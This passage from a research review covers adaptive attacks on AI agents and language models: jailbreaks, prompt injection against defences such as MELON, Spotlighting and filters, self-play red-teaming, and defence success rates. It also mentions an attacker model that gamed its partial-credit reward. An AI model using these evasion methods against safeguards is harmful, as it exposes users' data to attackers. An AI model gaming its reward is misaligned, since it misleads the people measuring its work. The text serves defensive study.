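| The number of episodes with the real victim, and separately with copies | Some attacks pay off late, and some need millions of practice runs |
| Return without an attack, the lowest return under attack, and CVaR with its $\alpha$ | A mean can hide a collapse |
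| Whether the developers used the same attackers to choose the victim | Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result |

For Walker, a claim about Advis's robustness that meets most of these requirements might read: after the policy was frozen, 2,328 attackers trained for up to two million steps each, and none of those limited to shifting each observation by at most 0.05 pushed the average return below 2,155. Readers can then judge whether that attacker resembles the one they are worried about.

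Shared software makes such reports easier to compare but doesn't make the attacks adaptive. Mohan and colleagues offer a library of common attacks, defences and metrics, and they tested 192 combinations of attack and defence. Temporal smoothing, which feeds the victim the average of its last three observations, did consistently well. But the library's attacks are standard gradient methods that receive the observation and the victim's policy, not the defence applied between them. Averaging three observations removes two-thirds of a false shift that changes sign at every step, but none of a shift that stays the same for three steps. An attacker who knew about the averaging could therefore easily get around it by keeping the shift constant. Tramèr and colleagues' advice to attack the whole defence would require testers to try this.

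### How strong an attacker to assume

A developer might object that real attackers have limits. Few can run a private copy of the victim for millions of steps, let alone do so thousands of times. Preparing for the worst conceivable attacker may also noticeably reduce everyday performance, as Advis did on Walker. Andam and colleagues themselves say that judging agents only by their lowest return can be too conservative when the stakes are modest.

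The objection is strongest when it concerns what the attacker knows and can access. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences for image classifiers against adaptive attackers of varying strength who couldn't inspect the network. Its reasoning was that a defence that fails against an attacker with full knowledge might still work against a weaker one. A developer who keeps the weights secret and limits how often outsiders can query the system may reasonably test against that weaker attacker, provided the developer discloses this when reporting the results.

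Limits on computing are less reassuring. At an assumed price of 5 cents per CPU-hour, the full set of 2,328 attackers costs about $70 for one victim, which almost anyone can afford. Larger systems cost far more to attack, but once one person has paid to find an attack, others can use it. After an expensive search found the cyclic attack on KataGo, a human player learned it and won without a computer. A thousand attackers trying one configuration each can also search as widely as one attacker trying a thousand.

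Testers can avoid choosing a single limit on the attacker's effort by reporting how much damage attackers do at each level of effort. Timbers and colleagues propose something similar for games like chess. In the strict sense, a strong program that loses to one brilliant line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, but an opponent needs more training to beat it. In Go, they found that the attacker took significantly longer to find an exploit when the victim searched more deeply. Results reported this way can still make the victim look too strong, since a better method of finding exploits might do the same damage with less effort. But they let a developer set the limit by how much effort an attacker could plausibly make, rather than by the resources the tester happened to have.

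## Adaptive attackers against language models, 2024–2026

The effort an attack takes matters a great deal for language models because anyone who can type can attack one. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developers trained the model not to give, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for a user. The model may then follow those instructions and, for example, forward the user's private emails.

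In most of this work, the victim's weights stay frozen during the attack. Some attackers are retrained adversaries, which update their own weights against each new defence. Others keep their weights fixed and revise their approach after reading the victim's replies. Unlike the language-model shapers described earlier, neither kind tries to steer what the victim learns.

### Training a language model to attack

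The attacker is usually a language model too. It reads a description of the goal and writes a message. The victim replies with its defences on, and a scoring program turns the reply into a reward. After many attempts, a policy gradient step raises the probability of the messages that received the highest rewards.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, gave their attacker five tries per session and counted the best score. After each try, the attacker saw the victim's reply and its own score. They ran 32 sessions for each target and updated the attacker with an algorithm called GRPO, which calculates each session's advantage by comparing its reward $R_i$ with those of the whole group:

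$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

The reward signal is often sparse. If the attacker receives 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and all 32 sessions fail, no session does better than average, so the attacker learns nothing. With a 1% chance of success per session, all 32 fail 72% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, they all fail 97% of the time. The chess attacker that never won a game had the same problem.

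Nasr and colleagues got around this by giving partial credit. The reward rose as the text the attacker wanted became more probable, even if the victim wrote something else. But against one defence, the attacker learned to exploit partial credit by repeating a phrase many times, which raised its score but revealed nothing about the defence's robustness. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

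The attacker may also end up using only a few strategies. Training makes whatever worked first more likely, and a frozen victim creates no pressure to find alternatives. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker against a fixed defender and sorted its attacks into 35 tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks. Such an attacker can have a high success rate while revealing only one weakness.

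A diversity bonus counters this by adding a reward for novelty:

$$R'(x)=R(x)+\lambda\,d(x,X)$$

Here $d(x,X)$ measures how much attack $x$ differs from the set $X$ of earlier attacks, and $\lambda$ sets how much this difference counts. If $\lambda$ is too large, the attacker is rewarded more for unusual attacks than for successful ones. Another way to preserve variety is to sort candidate attacks into categories by properties such as length and keep the best in each. Nasr and colleagues did this in an attack that searches without updating any weights.

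### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Nasr and colleagues published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They used four families of attack:

- Gradient methods use the victim's weights to work out which words to change. They are unreliable for text, because words can't change by small amounts.
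- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker as described above.
- Search methods ask a language model to rewrite the most promising attacks so far, then keep the best results.
- Human attackers write and revise attacks themselves.

The team chose the attack methods it thought most likely to work against each defence. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt. It succeeded in every test against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which train the model on examples of attacks.

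The search attack was tested against prompt-injection defences in simulated office tasks. The table compares it with a stored attack from the benchmark. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Stored attack | Search attack | Ordinary tasks completed | Search attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% |
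| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt to make the user's request clearer. The next four are filters meant to recognise attacks, and MELON runs the model twice and compares its actions. PIGuard resisted the search best, but Gemini completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it.

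The stored attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a test using only that attack would have made the model look perfectly safe. Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success on this model from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe that running the search several times for each task would raise the success rates on GPT-5 Mini.

These attackers knew a lot about the defences. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the part of each paper that explained how its defence worked. Knowing how MELON worked raised the search attack's success rate on another model from 76% to 95%. An attacker could realistically know this much about a published defence, but a company can keep some details of its own defences secret.

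Nasr and colleagues also excluded systems such as CaMeL, an important kind of defence, because the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios. These systems decide which actions to take before the model reads any untrusted material, so an injected instruction can't add a new action. The researchers note that this approach suits only some tasks. A model can't plan every step in advance if a later step depends on what an email says.

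### People compared with automated search

Nasr and colleagues held a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They compared human attackers with the search attack on 29 combinations of model, defence and task, but made no direct comparison with the reinforcement-learning attacker, which they used against a separate set of defences.

In each of the 29 scenarios, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. That comparison favours people, since hundreds could try each scenario but the search ran only once. Only three participants tried every scenario. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. As a group, the people in this competition did better than the search, but there is little evidence that a skilled individual does.

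The competition also shows why a low success rate per message can be misleading. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, so an attacker would need about 250 submissions per success instead of nine. Participants still produced 69 successful attacks against MELON across all the models tested. The success rates are rough because they depend on who took part and how hard they tried. With Spotlighting, the success rate rose for four of the six models.

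### One round or fifteen

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how success rises when the attacker can try again. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as keeping a password secret or reviewing a paper without accepting forged instructions. In each "battle", the attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers its earlier messages, the replies and the scores. The victim starts afresh every round, as if a person kept opening a new chat. The attacker's weights don't change, so it adapts only through what it has read.

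Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and victim. Every pairing met five times in every scenario, for a total of 945 battles.

| Victim | Attacks that succeeded in round 1 | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so longer battles would probably have raised it further.

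The increase alone doesn't prove that the attacker learned anything. If every try had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be about 14%, close to Gemini's figure. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on three scenarios, in which all attackers had 15 tries but only some could see their past attempts. Attackers with a history won 13 of 36 battles, and those without won none.

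Memory can help the victim too. When the victim kept the conversation history and the attacker's instructions stayed the same, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%. With instructions written for a continuing conversation, the attacker succeeded only 15% of the time. These figures come from three scenarios and a single attacker model, but they suggest that developers should test a model in new chats as well as long ones, since an attacker who can open a new chat will do so.

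Attack success varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In a follow-up with 60 battles per victim, an Opus attacker got the password from Opus 38 times, from GPT-5.4 14 times and from Gemini 12 times. In the paper-review task, it fooled Opus 0 times, GPT-5.4 once and Gemini 47 times. The model with the lowest overall rate would therefore be a poor choice for guarding passwords.

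A simple defence was just as uneven. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph instructing the victim to trust its original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, this cut the attack success rate from 41% to 26%. Successful attacks fell from 13 out of 45 to none on the paper-review task but stayed at 18 out of 45 on the password task.

They also replayed the messages from 62 successful battles. The replays worked 67% of the time on the original victim and only 12% of the time on the other two. A model can therefore look much safer than it is when tested with attacks that worked on a different model.

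The benchmark's victims had no tools, and most pairings met only five times per scenario. The attackers were commercial models that sometimes refuse to write attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker that had no safety training. The results may therefore understate what a determined attacker can do.

### Developers who attack their own models

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The attacker plants text in an email or calendar entry to make the model send out private data, and the same text has to work for many users and conversations.

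The team trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks against earlier models, paired with the correct responses. They then tested it on 1,799 stored prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Results differed for new attacks optimised against Gemini 2.5 itself.

| Where the attacker planted the text | Attack method | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
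|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP, which explores a branching tree of possible attacks, still succeeded almost every time in the calendar test. Gemini's training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The training almost stopped Beam Search, which assembles strings of random-looking text, from working, but did much less against attacks in ordinary language. Shi and colleagues write that, without the new attacks, they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it was.

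In tests of eight added defences on Gemini 2.0, attacks tailored to the defence did worse than attacks designed for the undefended model in 8 of 24 comparisons, and at least as well in the other 16. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the optimiser a misleading signal without removing the weakness, as happened with image classifiers. They recommend testing with both kinds of attack.

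Combining defences helped. In the calendar test, a warning not to reveal private information had limited TAP's success rate to 10.8% against Gemini 2.0. With the same warning, the rate against Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. But such a warning could interfere when a user wants to share private information. All these tests were on the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent, a model that clicks and types on the user's behalf. A harmful task may take the agent tens or hundreds of steps, so a reward that comes only at the end gives the attacker little to learn from. OpenAI therefore lets the attacker test a draft attack in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returns the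 agent's actions and also its reasoning, which outsiders can't see.

When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and adjusts other safeguards, such as monitoring. By December 2025, OpenAI had given all Atlas users an agent updated this way. According to OpenAI, the attacker also found strategies that had not come up in its human testing or in outside reports. But the post gives no success rates, before or after the update, so readers can't judge how much safer the agent became. The process resembles the rounds of attack and repair on KataGo, in which researchers kept finding successful attackers. OpenAI says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

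### Training attacker and defender together

Developers can also train the attacker and the defender at the same time. Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, uses one language model for both roles, with different instructions for each. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make it harder to handle correctly, then the defender answers it and another model judges the result. The defender loses reward if its answer is harmful or if it refuses a harmless request, and the attacker gains what the defender loses. Without the penalty for refusing harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

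The attacker in this method adapts alongside the defender but is short-sighted. Each time the defender learns to resist an attack, that attack earns less reward, so training pushes the attacker toward others. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of its attacks, whereas a single tactic accounted for 86.3% of attacks by the attacker trained against a fixed defender.

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified game. Let $r(y_A,y_D)$ be the defender's reward when the attacker sends $y_A$ and the defender answers $y_D$. It is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one. The two sides play

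$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big]$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are their policies. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. Suppose it answered some prompt unsafely. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. But a defender that refused everything would earn at least 0, so the original defender could not have been playing a best response.

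Liu and colleagues note that the proof does not establish whether training reaches an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, alternating best responses can loop without reaching one. The theorem also requires an attacker that can produce any prompt, and "safe" means only that the judge rates the answer safe.

The proof has two further, less obvious gaps. It assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. For a random defender, the same argument shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least zero, so good answers could offset an occasional unsafe one on a prompt that the equilibrium attacker never sends. The proof also relies on a defender that refuses everything, but the version of the game that Liu and colleagues use to connect the theorem to their training forbids refusing harmless requests.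 A defender that refused only harmful requests could replace it, but would have to recognise them reliably.

In a talk on the same work, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) presented the theorem as a step towards provably safe models. She reported up to 95% fewer harmful outputs and only 5% more refusals. The 95% comes from easy cases, plainly worded harmful requests, on which one Llama model's rate of harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. The table shows the success rates of three existing attack methods that adapt to the model, before and after Self-RedTeam training. X-Teaming holds a conversation over several turns, PAIR keeps refining a single message, and AutoDAN uses an optimisation algorithm.

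| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88% → 62% | 30% → 15% | 52% → 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% → 80% | 31% → 19% | 56% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76% → 66% | 22% → 11% | 17% → 11% |

Every attack success rate fell, but the multi-turn attack still succeeded most of the time. None of the three attackers was trained by reinforcement learning against the finished defender, which would more closely match the tests that exposed KataGo's weaknesses.

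Self-play worked better than training on a fixed set of attacks. On a set of disguised harmful requests, the largest Qwen model originally gave harmful answers 74% of the time. Training on fixed attacks cut this to 51%, and self-play cut it to 37%. Both versions also trained on ordinary conversations. Without these, self-play produced even safer answers, but the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 37% to 21%.

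### Query limits, cost and the value of blocking known attacks

Researchers disagree about how many tries a test should allow. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can fail at all. They consider a defence insecure if an attacker with a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. A company might reply that it can limit queries and close suspicious accounts.

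The search attack weakens that reply. When it succeeded, it typically needed 13 to 46 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the defence, and 38 to 110 against GPT-5 Mini. A query limit low enough to stop it might also inconvenience ordinary users, and attackers can open several accounts. Limits should work better against attacks that must succeed for many users at once, since most of those in Shi and colleagues' tests took more than a thousand queries. Attackers can avoid limits by practising on a different model, though few attacks carried over in Jain and colleagues' replays.

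Money is a weaker barrier for attackers. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to create a highly successful attack on an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. No comparable figure is available for the reinforcement-learning attackers, which probably cost much more to train. For defenders, self-play training took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, and filters that block ordinary work are a daily burden.

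The sharpest disagreement is over defences trained on known attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that those they tested give essentially no protection against an adaptive attacker. Shi and colleagues consider such training necessary because it makes attacks harder and adds to the effect of other safeguards, but they do not consider it sufficient. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop unsophisticated attackers, and Shi and colleagues insist on new attacks for every new model.

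Blocking known attacks seems worthwhile because most attackers will copy what has worked before, and Jain and colleagues' replays show that copied attacks often succeed against the same model. Blocking gives much less protection against someone prepared to search for new attacks. For actions that could do serious harm, such as sending money, limiting what the model can do is safer than relying on it to recognise every attack.
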